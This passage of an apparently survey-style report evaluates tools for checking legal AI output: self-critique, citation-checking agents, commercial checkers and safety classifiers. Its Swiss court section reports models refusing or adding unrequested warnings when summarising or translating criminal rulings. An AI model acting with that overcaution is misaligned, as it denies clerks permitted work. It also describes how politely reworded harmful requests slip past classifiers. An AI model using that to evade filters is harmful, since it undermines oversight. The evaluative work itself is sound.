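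The second row is surprising, because a missed exception can reverse the advice. The researchers feared that, without a passage directly supporting the correction, a model would replace one distortion with another. That is a good reason not to rewrite the claim automatically, but a product could still warn the tenant or worker that the article contains an exception.

Rewriting sometimes helps. One answer stated that the wage for a new job must be at least 85 percent of the wage for the old one. The checker found a contradiction, and the corrected answer instead used the wage for the job the employee was doing on probation. In another case, the original answer was fine, but the rewrite broke down into a repeating string of article numbers.

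The researchers ran one set-up in Vietnamese and three in English. In each, fewer than 27 percent of answers had every claim supported, and the checker triggered corrections in 15 to 28 percent of answers. In the English set-ups, correction raised the average citation score by 0.022 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. It brought no reliable gain on obligations, exceptions, procedures, conclusions or support. The overall score got worse for 14 to 46 percent of the corrected answers, depending on the set-up.

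Even these modest gains are uncertain because they come from automatic scores. Two people with Vietnamese legal training rated answers to 27 of the questions. The automatic score for support tended to be higher where the raters thought the answer was less well grounded in the law (a correlation of −0.35). GPT-4o-mini produced that score and had also split and checked the claims.

The search step also limited the results, since the five articles it returned included, on average, only 36 to 40 percent of those a full answer needed. An answer that faithfully follows the wrong article can still pass the check, as the *Javins* answer would for the tenant in Houston.

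### When to flag and when to rewrite

A model can fail to correct an error even when told its answer is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models which of their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. This raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 points over letting the models reconsider unaided, and further rounds added almost nothing. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes earlier work in which models kept wrong answers even after specific criticism from a critic that had the correct answer.

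Criticism from a badly informed checker can be worse than none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model write text to meet a list of requirements and then revise it. The text met 84 percent of the requirements at first, but only 70 percent after the model revised it using feedback from a checker that could not see the list. When the model was told only to revise, the text met 87 percent, and when it was given an exact list of its failures, the text met 90 percent.

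For legal text, these results favour flagging over automatic rewriting. A wrong flag makes a lawyer spend time opening the source, but a wrong rewrite replaces a correct statement with a false one, and the reader may never see the original. Flags are less useful to a tenant who cannot judge the source, so an assistant for the public has a stronger reason to withhold the answer or refer the person to someone who can help.

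Both approaches can miss omissions, because a claim check only examines what the answer contains. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that missing steps were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect in a chain of reasoning. The Vietnamese gate partly avoids this problem by searching the cited article for exceptions that the claim left out, but it cannot find an exception in an article that the answer never cites.

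### Whether the writer and the checker share blind spots

GANDR's Drafter and Critic are the same model in two separate conversations. Hiding the Drafter's reasoning stops the Critic from going along with it, but both may misread a passage in the same way. If the Drafter mistook a party's announcement for the court's ruling, as Westlaw's tool did with *Bragg*, a Critic prone to the same error would find the words in the opinion and approve the claim. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave testing a different model as the Critic to future work.

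Good evidence supports the objection. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The benefit was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

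Buying the checker from another company only partly protects against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

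By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models made mostly different mistakes as checkers, with an average overlap of 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because they looked only at questions that both models had got wrong. Two checkers may fail in the same way when they both get an item wrong, even if that rarely happens.

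In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in Korean code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Reviewing in a fresh conversation with the same model, as GANDR does, was not significantly better than reviewing in the original conversation. The study was small, had one author and included no legal text, but it is a reason not to expect much from hiding the reasoning from the reviewer.

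The source text can make up for much of the knowledge that the writer and checker both lack. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an assistant told a user that its documents did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A checker given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. Given the documents as well, the same checker found the price per square foot. In a larger test, the best checker without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the weakest checker with the source scored 0.775. The most relevant 11 percent of a source was enough to preserve 98 percent of the recall.

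AI models from different companies still misread sources they have been given. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 configurations from three companies, all with access to the cited page. With the ordinary prompt, every one missed at least 39 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions.

A different kind of model may be more independent. Demir tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and five possible holdings for the case the passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one and made "none of these" the right answer. Six ordinary language models picked a holding anyway in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. In one published example, all six picked the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

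The best language model gave half as many wrong citations when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. Disagreements went to a person, including some where the right holding was on the list. The most cautious decision model, Jev, rejected the correct holding in 26 percent of the questions that had one. Decision models are also not fully independent of ordinary models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two tended to make the same mistakes when grading written work.

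## Software agents that look up and verify citations

GANDR gives its checker the source text, but a court clerk who receives a brief has only the citations and must find each opinion before checking the brief against it. A citation-checking agent finds the opinions and does the checking. It needs search tools because models recall citations badly. In LegalCiteBench, a test of 21 models without such tools, the best model scored 6.8 out of 100 at supplying the right citation, according to a summary by the computing company Phala.

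### How an agent checks a brief

Liu and colleagues built an agent that can run on different language models. It checks an excerpt in these steps:

1. It lists every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marks each one as pending.
2. It takes one action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web, or searching an opinion for quoted words.
3. It updates the list with the result, marking items as correct or false when it has enough evidence.
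4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has checked everything or reached a limit of 30 steps, then returns the passages it considers false.

The agent uses Bayesian optimal experimental design, which means it tries to pick the action with the highest expected information gain, I(θ; observation | action, history). Here θ represents which citations are false, and the gain is how much an action's result is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ, given the agent's earlier actions and their results. Looking up a confirmed citation again would gain nothing. The model estimates the gain by judgment instead of calculating it.

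The written list was important. The researchers also tried an agent design called Reflexion, which lost track of its own verdicts when a check took many steps.

One brief in the test cites *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442 ("WL" marks a Westlaw number). CourtListener had no match. The agent, running on GPT-5, searched the web and found a document from another federal case that cites *Walters* by the same number. Google Scholar returned nothing, but the agent reasoned that an unpublished order might not appear there, and correctly marked the citation as real.

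Finding the same citation in another document is weaker evidence that a case exists when the citation is recent. The law firm in *LNU v. Blanche* cited the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" in two briefs, so an agent that found one of them could have taken it as confirmation of the other. A judge's opinion that cites the case is better evidence than a party's brief.

### How the researchers planted the errors

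To measure how well agents do this, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are the model-written holdings that Dahl and colleagues had checked in Westlaw for their study, of which 258 are false.

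| Error | How the researchers planted it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | They used a made-up reporter and random numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 158 |
| Mismatched case name | They swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong pinpoint | They changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion, such as 514 to 511 | 177 |
| Misquotation | A model replaced one or two words with synonyms, such as "falls" with "resides" | 167 |
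| Misrepresented holding | A model changed the rule, for example by reversing who has the burden of proof; this row also includes the false statements from the earlier study | 416 |

The non-existent citations use made-up reporters, so they are easier to catch than many in real filings, where an invented case often has a real reporter and a plausible page number. The researchers also did not alter any citation that CourtListener could not find, so the planted errors include no invented case with a believable Westlaw number. Such cases may be the hardest for a free tool to detect.

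### What the agents caught

The researchers kept 390 excerpts for the test. They counted an error as caught if the text an agent flagged contained the false passage or fell within that passage. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and access to CourtListener and the web.

| Model | Precision without search | Recall without search | Precision as an agent | Recall as an agent |
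|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.9% | 58.2% | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 43.5% | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.9% | 31.5% | 28.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | – | – | 76.1% | 62.8% |

Each model that the researchers tested with and without an agent setup caught more errors with it. But Gemini and the small open model Qwen also raised so many more false alarms that a smaller share of their flags was correct. GPT-5 caught the most errors, although about three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but its flags were much more reliable.

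Recall varied widely with the type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

GPT-5 caught 83.2 percent of misrepresented holdings, the most encouraging result because no database lookup can catch these errors. It still missed about one in six.

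Claude Code's 3.6 percent on pinpoints may reflect the set-up more than the model. GPT-5's instructions explained at length how to use the page markers in an opinion, while Claude Code seems to have received a shorter version. The published percentages also imply that the researchers scored Claude Code against a list of 331 errors and GPT-5 against 314, so their results are not exactly comparable.

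GPT-5's score on pinpoints rose from 18.2 percent in the May 2026 version of *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* to 52.8 percent in a later version. Liu and colleagues had blamed the low score on missing page numbers, not the model. The revised agent could see page markers in many opinions, which probably explains most of the rise. Overall precision fell from 47.6 to 40.8 percent over the same period.

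Missing page numbers probably do not explain all the remaining misses. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or page numbers, but GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pinpoints. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, where GPT-5 received the cited page, it caught 77 percent of the wrong pages in legal briefs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different briefs, but it suggests that errors occur both in finding the page and in reading it.

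That paper also tested newer models on briefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7 percent of wrong pages while flagging 11.9 percent of good citations, and GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode caught 82 percent while flagging 14.4 percent. These models did not have to find the source. Among models tested as agents that must find the source, Opus 4.8 is the newest with published results on LePhantomCite, and newer models may well do better.

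### Why GPT-5 missed errors

Based on the percentages, GPT-5 missed 49 errors. About 37 percent of the misses happened because the agent used up its 30 steps before verifying the citation. It reached that limit in 29.5 percent of excerpts, although half of all excerpts contain at most two citations.

Many of those steps were wasted. In about 40 percent of excerpts, the agent looked up the same citation more than once, often after a search had found nothing. In 8 percent, it found a quotation in an opinion and then searched the same opinion again with slightly different words. If the second search failed, the agent sometimes treated a quotation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

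Another 31 percent of the misses came from unreliable behaviour. The agent sometimes returned its answer in the wrong format, stopped before checking every citation, or left a quotation or holding off its list.

Claude Code repeated itself much less, and only 7.4 percent of its searches and other tool calls were exact duplicates. But 21.5 percent of its calls to CourtListener were invalid, because it guessed commands instead of looking up which ones were available.

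A higher limit would probably help GPT-5, but it would take more time and money. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. At roughly two citations per excerpt, a brief with 1,000 citations would need more than 7,000 steps. The agent would also have more chances to lose its place.

### Errors that people had made

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief gave the volume number of a case as 216 instead of 276. Another cited the Supreme Court's *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe".

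The researchers added the clear mistakes to the answer key. They listed doubtful passages separately, such as "fact checking" where the opinion has "factchecking", and did not penalise a model whether or not it flagged them. They looked for human errors only among GPT-5's false alarms about case names, quotations and whether a case exists. Some of its apparent false alarms about page numbers and holdings may therefore be correct too, which would make its true precision somewhat higher than 40.8 percent.

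These finds are good evidence that an agent can help a careful lawyer before filing. A wrong digit in a volume number is easy to overlook and takes seconds to fix.

### Cases that the free databases lack

The researchers collected briefs containing 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, or about 10 percent. Most of those 2,854 were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener may hold the same decision without that number, so the lookup can fail even when the decision is in the database.

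CourtListener could not find 132 of the correct citations in the test set. Claude Code flagged about 11 percent of these as false, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5 and 65.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Weaker models seemed to treat a failed lookup as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 more often searched further, confirming 40 of the citations through other sources and leaving another 33 undecided.

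Claude Code avoided false alarms by searching for the decision itself instead of its Westlaw number. This confirms that the case exists but not that the number belongs to it, so a real case cited with the wrong number could pass.

A checker should show undecided citations separately from false ones, so that the user knows which still need looking up.

Better models cannot settle every undecided citation, because the missing information is often behind a paywall. Even PACER, the U.S. federal courts' official system for public records, charges by the page. Canada's national database, CanLII, is free, but it did not allow automated agents as of May 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. They want courts to provide free access to all case reporters and official versions of opinions.

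### What happens when false citations are rarer

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false (1,107 of 4,499). The researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts to create a balanced test, and they warn that this does not reflect the real rate. In their drafting experiment, 6.57 percent of GPT-5.1's citations were false, and at that rate an agent's precision would be lower than on this test.

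The fall in the false positive rate can be estimated from the published figures. At the benchmark's error rate, 2,460 of every 10,000 citations are false and 7,540 are correct. GPT-5 catches 84.4 percent of the false ones, or 2,076. Only 40.8 percent of its flags are right, so it must raise about 5,088 flags, of which 3,012 are false alarms. Its false positive rate is therefore about 40 percent (3,012 of 7,540). The same calculation for Claude Code gives about 6.4 percent.

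Now suppose that only 657 of the 10,000 citations are false, and that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| False citations caught, of 657 | 555 | 413 |
| Correct citations flagged, of 9,343 | 3,732 | 601 |
| All flags | 4,287 | 1,014 |
| Precision | 13% | 41% |

A lawyer using GPT-5 would have to check nearly eight flags to find one real error, compared with two or three for Claude Code. But Claude Code would miss 244 false citations, while GPT-5 would miss only 102. A lawyer about to sign an important brief might accept the extra work, but a court that wanted to screen every filing probably could not. If an assistant for the public withheld every citation GPT-5 flagged, it would withhold about four in ten correct ones.

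The calculation is only illustrative. The benchmark scores whole passages, but an agent may separately flag the case name, quotation and holding that come with a single citation. The 6.57 percent figure also covers only invented cases and mismatched names, which GPT-5 caught every time in the test. But even if it caught all 657, its precision would rise only to 15 percent, meaning that 85 percent of its flags would still be false alarms.

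### Citation checkers sold to lawyers

Software companies now sell citation checkers as separate products or as part of writing tools. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's 2026 column in the ABA Journal, describes several.

| Product | What it is meant to check | Price |
|---|---|---|
| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Existence, quotations, holdings | Part of a subscription |
| Clearbrief Cite Check Report | Citations to cases and to the evidence | Part of a subscription |
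| Benchly Beyond Assure | Existence, format, whether the case fits the text | Part of a subscription |
| BrentWorks CiteSentinel | Validity of the cited cases | From $19.99 per document |
| LawDroid CiteCheck AI | Existence | Up to five documents free |
| CaseRead | Existence | Free, up to 50,000 characters at a time |
| GroundTruth | Text against public records and court documents | Free |

RealityCheck first uses fixed rules to compare volumes, courts and case names with legal databases, then uses AI to judge whether the opinion contains the quoted words and supports the statement it is cited for. It labels each citation green, yellow or red, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026). BriefCatch also offers the tool to the federal and state courts among its customers.

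BriefCatch tested RealityCheck on the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*. According to IT Brief UK, the company says the tool found every legal-authority error that the court later identified, plus seven more. That is a good result on a real brief with subtle errors, but it is the company's own account of a single brief, which it chose knowing it was full of mistakes. The reported results also do not show how many correct citations the tool would wrongly flag in an ordinary brief.

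Clearbrief's tool works inside Microsoft Word, where it scores how closely each sentence matches its source in meaning and flags low scores. The company told LawNext that it uses "classic" rather than generative AI, so the checker cannot add hallucinations of its own. Its scores can still be wrong. A sentence on the same subject as its source might score well even if it misstates the ruling, as the one about "100% healed" policies does.

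Clearbrief also partly solves the problem of Westlaw numbers by mapping them to the same cases in databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex. If it still cannot display a case, the user can upload a copy. The finished report records how the staff dealt with each flag, including their reasons for ignoring any, so the partner who signs the brief can see who checked what.

NexLaw (2026), a vendor whose plans start at $229 per user per month, advertises a "99.9 percent citation match rate" and says that it was audited against Lexis and Westlaw. The figure seems to measure how often citations match a database record. The company also says on its page that a lawyer must still read the decision to confirm that it supports the argument.

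No independent study appears to have published error rates for any of these checkers. Black recommends asking about accuracy but gives no figures. LawNext's trial of CiteCheck AI was independent, but it covered only the *Mata* filing and one of the reviewer's own briefs. The closest rigorous study is by Magesh and colleagues, who tested older research assistants that answer questions rather than tools that check a finished brief.

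A fair test of citation checkers would be relatively easy to run because the LePhantomCite data and code are public. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use the benchmark to audit checkers before buying them. A useful audit would report recall for each type of error and the false positive rate on ordinary briefs, since a tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss every wrong pinpoint citation.

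Free Law Project also offers several free tools for checking AI's work against court records. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) says anyone can use them. Georgia Tech announced another free tool, meant for lawyers, in *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

Lawyers also need to know whether their software checks citations at all. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented authorities had appeared in eight court filings. Brinsa writes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and ran its own citation check.

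## Toxicity and safety classifiers on legal text

Safety classifiers check for harmful text, such as a threatening letter or a fake receipt. Citation checkers would not stop an assistant from drafting either one, because they only check for errors.

### From a text to a verdict

A safety classifier takes in a text, scores it against a list of labels, and applies a threshold to reach a decision. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small classifier of the same name that works in these steps:

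1. The developer supplies the text and the labels. These are "safe" and "unsafe", 14 kinds of harm such as violence or privacy violation, and "benign".
2. The model gives each label a score, s, which can be any number.
3. The software turns each harm score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives 50 percent and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. It does this separately for each label because a text can be harmful in several ways at once.
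4. It keeps every label with a probability of at least 50 percent. If no label reaches that, it keeps the most probable one.
5. It also picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" has the higher score.
6. It flags the text if it picked "unsafe" or kept any kind of harm.

Suppose the software flags a tenant's angry letter because it scores 0.4 for violence, which corresponds to a probability of 60 percent. If the developer raised the threshold to 70 percent, the letter would pass, provided that "benign" scored higher than violence and the model also picked "safe". With a higher threshold, the software raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful text.

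GLiGuard checks a text in less than a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics processor, so a legal assistant could run it on every answer.

### Harmful text and false text

A safety classifier would probably pass the fake "Varghese" opinion from *Mata v. Avianca*, because it imitates the sober language of a court, but might flag an accurate witness statement about an assault.

GLiGuard's list includes "misinformation", which it defines as demonstrably false claims presented as fact. But GLiGuard has only the text and no database of cases, so it cannot detect that "Varghese" does not exist. The text may also be identical whether the assistant invented a case by mistake or a user asked for a fake one. Only the request shows the difference, which is a good reason to check requests as well as answers.

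Classifiers can also react to single words. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard labelled a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, and a demand that a politician "be brought to justice" as violence. Lawyers often use both expressions.

The tests that developers use to choose a classifier can make this worse. A widely used test set from OpenAI labels some accounts of accidents as unsafe, including one by a cyclist who went over the handlebars and bent two fingers back. GLiGuard classified these accounts as safe, which lowered its score. A developer who chose a filter by its score on that test would favour one that flags personal injury clients' descriptions of their accidents.

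Some evidence suggests that good filters handle such accounts well. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on messages in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service flagged none of 126 victims' accounts of past incidents, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The accounts also do not cover ongoing abuse, which someone who needs a protective order may be describing.

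The service had more trouble with harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by only a few words, and wrongly flagged 10 of 171. Legal texts often resemble harmful messages this closely. For example, "He said he would kill me" is evidence, but its wording is close to that of the threat "I will kill you."

### Nineteen classifiers on legal requests

The most direct evidence comes from *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 classifiers in eight fields, including law. It began with seven documents on the use of AI in legal work. Five came from the American Bar Association and the bars of California, Florida, Texas and the District of Columbia, and two from the National Center for State Courts and the judiciary of England and Wales.

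A model read the documents and listed the ways someone could ask an AI system for help with a malicious, illegal or unethical act in a legal matter. Its instructions gave examples such as forging evidence, coaching a witness to lie and leaking privileged documents. This produced 200 rules in 75 categories, including fraudulent filings, document forgery and discrimination.

The instructions also told the model to leave out lawyers' routine duties, such as competence and honest billing. The test therefore doesn't cover the careless use of invented cases, the problem recorded in Charlotin's database. It does cover deliberate invention, and one category from the D.C. Bar's opinion is "Fabricated Legal Authorities".

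For each rule, a model wrote five harmful requests and five harmless ones on the same subject. It then reworded the harmful requests to sound well-intentioned, without changing what they asked for. The table shows how eight of the classifiers did. Both columns are unweighted averages over the seven documents.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 86.6% | 91.7% |
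| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 74.3% | 10.6% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 63.8% | 2.1% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 55.7% | 0.1% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 33.1% | 8.6% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.3% | 0% |
| OpenAI text moderation | 0% | 0% |

LlamaGuard 2 caught more harmful requests than any other classifier, but only because it flagged nearly everything. It flagged 51 of the 55 harmless requests (92.7 percent) on the California rules and all 40 on the Texas rules. LlamaGuard 4 was slightly more likely to flag a harmless request than a harmful one, so it was useless for telling them apart.

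The Microsoft and OpenAI filters had the opposite problem. Developers use them mainly to find hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a politely worded request for a forged lease contains none of these. The filters may still be good at finding threats, but their scores mean that a legal service with one of them has almost no protection against requests for help with fraud.

Most users of a legal service presumably have honest questions, so false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, Granite Guardian would catch 74 of them and wrongly flag about 1,050 honest requests. WildGuard would catch 64 and wrongly flag about 200. LLM Guard would catch 56 and wrongly flag about 10. LLM Guard looks like the best of the three for a public service that blocks whatever its filter flags, although it misses nearly half of the harmful requests.

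These figures are a rough guide at best. A model wrote the requests, and real users who want a forged document may ask for one openly, which would make their requests easier to catch. The classifiers are also at least a year and a half old. GLiGuard is newer, but Zaratiana and colleagues tested it only on general safety benchmarks, where it scored higher on average than LlamaGuard 4. That is weak evidence of how it would handle legal requests, since some classifiers that did badly on law did well in other fields. LlamaGuard 4, for example, caught 76 percent of harmful requests about cybersecurity.

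### When the classifier also sees the answer

A filter on a legal assistant's output would normally see the question and the answer together. Kang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on such pairs, using answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and dropping the requests it refused. The averages below cover only the requests it answered.

| Classifier | Harmful caught, request alone | Harmful caught, with answer | Harmless flagged, with answer |
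|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 57% | 57% | 1% |
| LLM Guard | 48% | 29% | under 1% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 30% | 65% | 57% |

Granite Guardian went from the most useful classifier in this group to one that flagged almost nothing. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the researchers seem to have labelled each question-and-answer pair by its question. If o4-mini gave a lawful answer to a dishonest question, a classifier that passed the pair would still be marked wrong. But NVIDIA's classifier changed in the other direction and began to flag more than half of the harmless pairs. A developer therefore cannot assume that a filter that works on questions will also work on answers.

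### Legal advice as a category of harm

Some classifiers treat legal advice itself as a risk. GLiGuard's list of harms includes "Regulated Advice", defined as "Unauthorized provision of legal, medical, financial, or other professionally regulated guidance". Any one harm on the list is enough to trigger a flag, so a correct answer about a tenant's right to repairs could count as unsafe just because it is legal advice.

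The word "unauthorized" makes the label hard to apply because licensing law determines whether a service may give legal advice. A law firm's assistant and an unlicensed chatbot can give a tenant the same sentence, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from that sentence alone.

Meta's LlamaGuard models have had a similar category, "specialized advice", since version 2. This may explain much of their tendency to flag harmless legal requests. LlamaGuard 1, which didn't have the category, flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless requests in the law test. The larger LlamaGuard 3 model flagged 71.5 percent.

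Results from other fields fit this explanation. Kang and colleagues' published scores imply that LlamaGuard 2 wrongly flagged roughly three-quarters of harmless requests about finance, another regulated profession, but only about a tenth of those about human resources. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for instance by removing the category and rerunning the models. They used each classifier's default settings, as a developer might.

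The obvious remedy is to remove the "Regulated Advice" category. A developer can do this because GLiGuard reads its labels along with the text and was trained with some labels missing at random. The developer could even drop the whole list of harms and rely on "safe" and "unsafe". On four general tests of answers, GLiGuard's average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 82.7 out of 100 with or without the list. The model could still have learned from its training examples to treat some legal advice as unsafe, so the developer would need to test it on real legal answers.

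### Refusals in criminal cases

Even without a filter, an assistant may refuse legal work because of how its developer trained the model. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal rulings often describe sexual and violent offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add a warning.

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with five open models similar to the court's. They searched more than 15,000 public documents from the court's criminal division and chose the 100 most disturbing passages, of which 89 concerned sexual offences or minors. They asked the models to summarise or translate each passage in French, German, Italian and English. Three other models judged the responses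 by majority vote.

| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama refused to summarise one passage about a man who had been alone with his daughter, who was nearly seven. Qwen3 summarised it without comment. Gemma also summarised it, but first called the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse". A clerk may find such a comment more troubling than a refusal, because it can look like an attempt to influence how the court sees the case.

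The refusals were also erratic. Llama refused 13.6 percent of translations into French but only 1.9 percent of translations of the same passages into German. About a quarter of the variation in whether a model refused or added a warning was due to chance, so a clerk who tried again might get the translation. In a smaller test on Llama, a one-sentence instruction identifying the court as the user cut refusals by half.

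Rates in ordinary criminal work are probably much lower, since the researchers chose the worst passages they could find. But a defence lawyer with a sexual assault case may have a whole file of such passages, and a single refusal can leave a gap in a summary.

There is little evidence about other kinds of legal work. The Swiss test covers only summaries and translations of criminal rulings, and it does not measure how often an assistant refuses to help someone describing their own experience. Similar refusals seem likely in asylum cases, where people describe torture, and in custody disputes, where parents describe violence at home.

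### What a filter can usefully catch

A legal service still has good reasons to use a safety classifier. Four kinds of harm seem worth checking for, but each closely resembles something harmless.

| Harm | Text to stop | Similar text to let through |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | A letter that threatens a landlord | A complaint that quotes a landlord's threats |
| Discrimination | An advert that turns away families with children | A discrimination claim that quotes the advert |
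| Forged evidence | A fake receipt for repairs | Advice on how to show that a receipt is fake |
| Personal data | Another client's address | The tenant's own address on a court form |

Existing products are best suited to detecting abusive language. The service tested in *SITO* caught 86 to 89 percent of English bullying messages, depending on the run. An assistant rarely needs to write abuse of its own, so a filter that exempts quotations should block little legitimate text.

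Discrimination is harder for a classifier to detect, because the worst examples may be polite. A landlord could ask for a lease clause that limits a flat to "quiet professional couples" without mentioning children. Whether the clause is unlawful may depend on local law.

A filter needs to be given the user's request to detect forged evidence, because whether a document is forged evidence depends on its purpose. A receipt for £200 of plumbing work looks the same whether or not a plumber ever came, so a filter that is given only the receipt can't tell whether it is forged.

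A fixed rule can find personal data that has a regular format, such as a social security number, but deciding whether the data belongs in the document is harder. Court forms require names and addresses, so a filter that removed them all would make the forms useless. The software could instead flag any personal data in an answer that the user did not supply.

### Stock filters and filters with their own rules

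A stock filter is ready to use and someone else maintains it, but its categories suit a general chatbot, and the law results show how badly they can fit legal text. A legal service can instead write its own rules. For example, a tenants' service might allow explanations of how to contest an eviction but block requests to backdate a notice.

A legal service can apply such rules by giving them to a model along with the text. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that can adopt a new written policy without further training and names the rule that a text breaks. In one example, it flagged an outline of self-replicating software that the test's annotators had called safe, and cited the section of the policy that forbids help with malware. When the classifier makes a mistake, a legal service could use the cited rule to correct its policy. Despite the paper's title, its published examples include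 malware and a bomb threat, but no court papers.

Another way is to train a classifier on examples from the service itself. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) show how much the choice of examples can matter. They trained three versions of their classifier, LR-GUARD, each on a different collection of requests, and tested all three on one of those collections, ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 83.7, compared with 70.4 and 69.3 for the other two. The tests did not cover law, but a gap of more than 13 points is a good reason to expect a filter trained on general chat to do worse on legal questions than one trained on them.

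LR-GUARD's design may also suit legal text. It was trained to compare a harmless reading of a request with a harmful one before classifying it. For example, "Can I delete my texts before the hearing?" could come from someone who wants to destroy evidence or someone asking whether deletion is allowed. The classifier also lists the phrases that led it to label a request unsafe, so a reviewer could quickly see if a quoted threat had triggered the label.

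A filter with its own rules costs more because someone with legal knowledge has to write and update them. The service also has to test the filter on many harmless requests. To be reasonably sure that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of them, a developer would need to test about 300 without a false alarm. The California part of Kang and colleagues' test had only 55.

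## Verification by lawyers and judges

Courts and regulators mostly leave checking to the professional who uses the output. On this view, a legal AI assistant needs no checks of its own because a lawyer will verify its text before advising a client or filing anything.

### The duty to check

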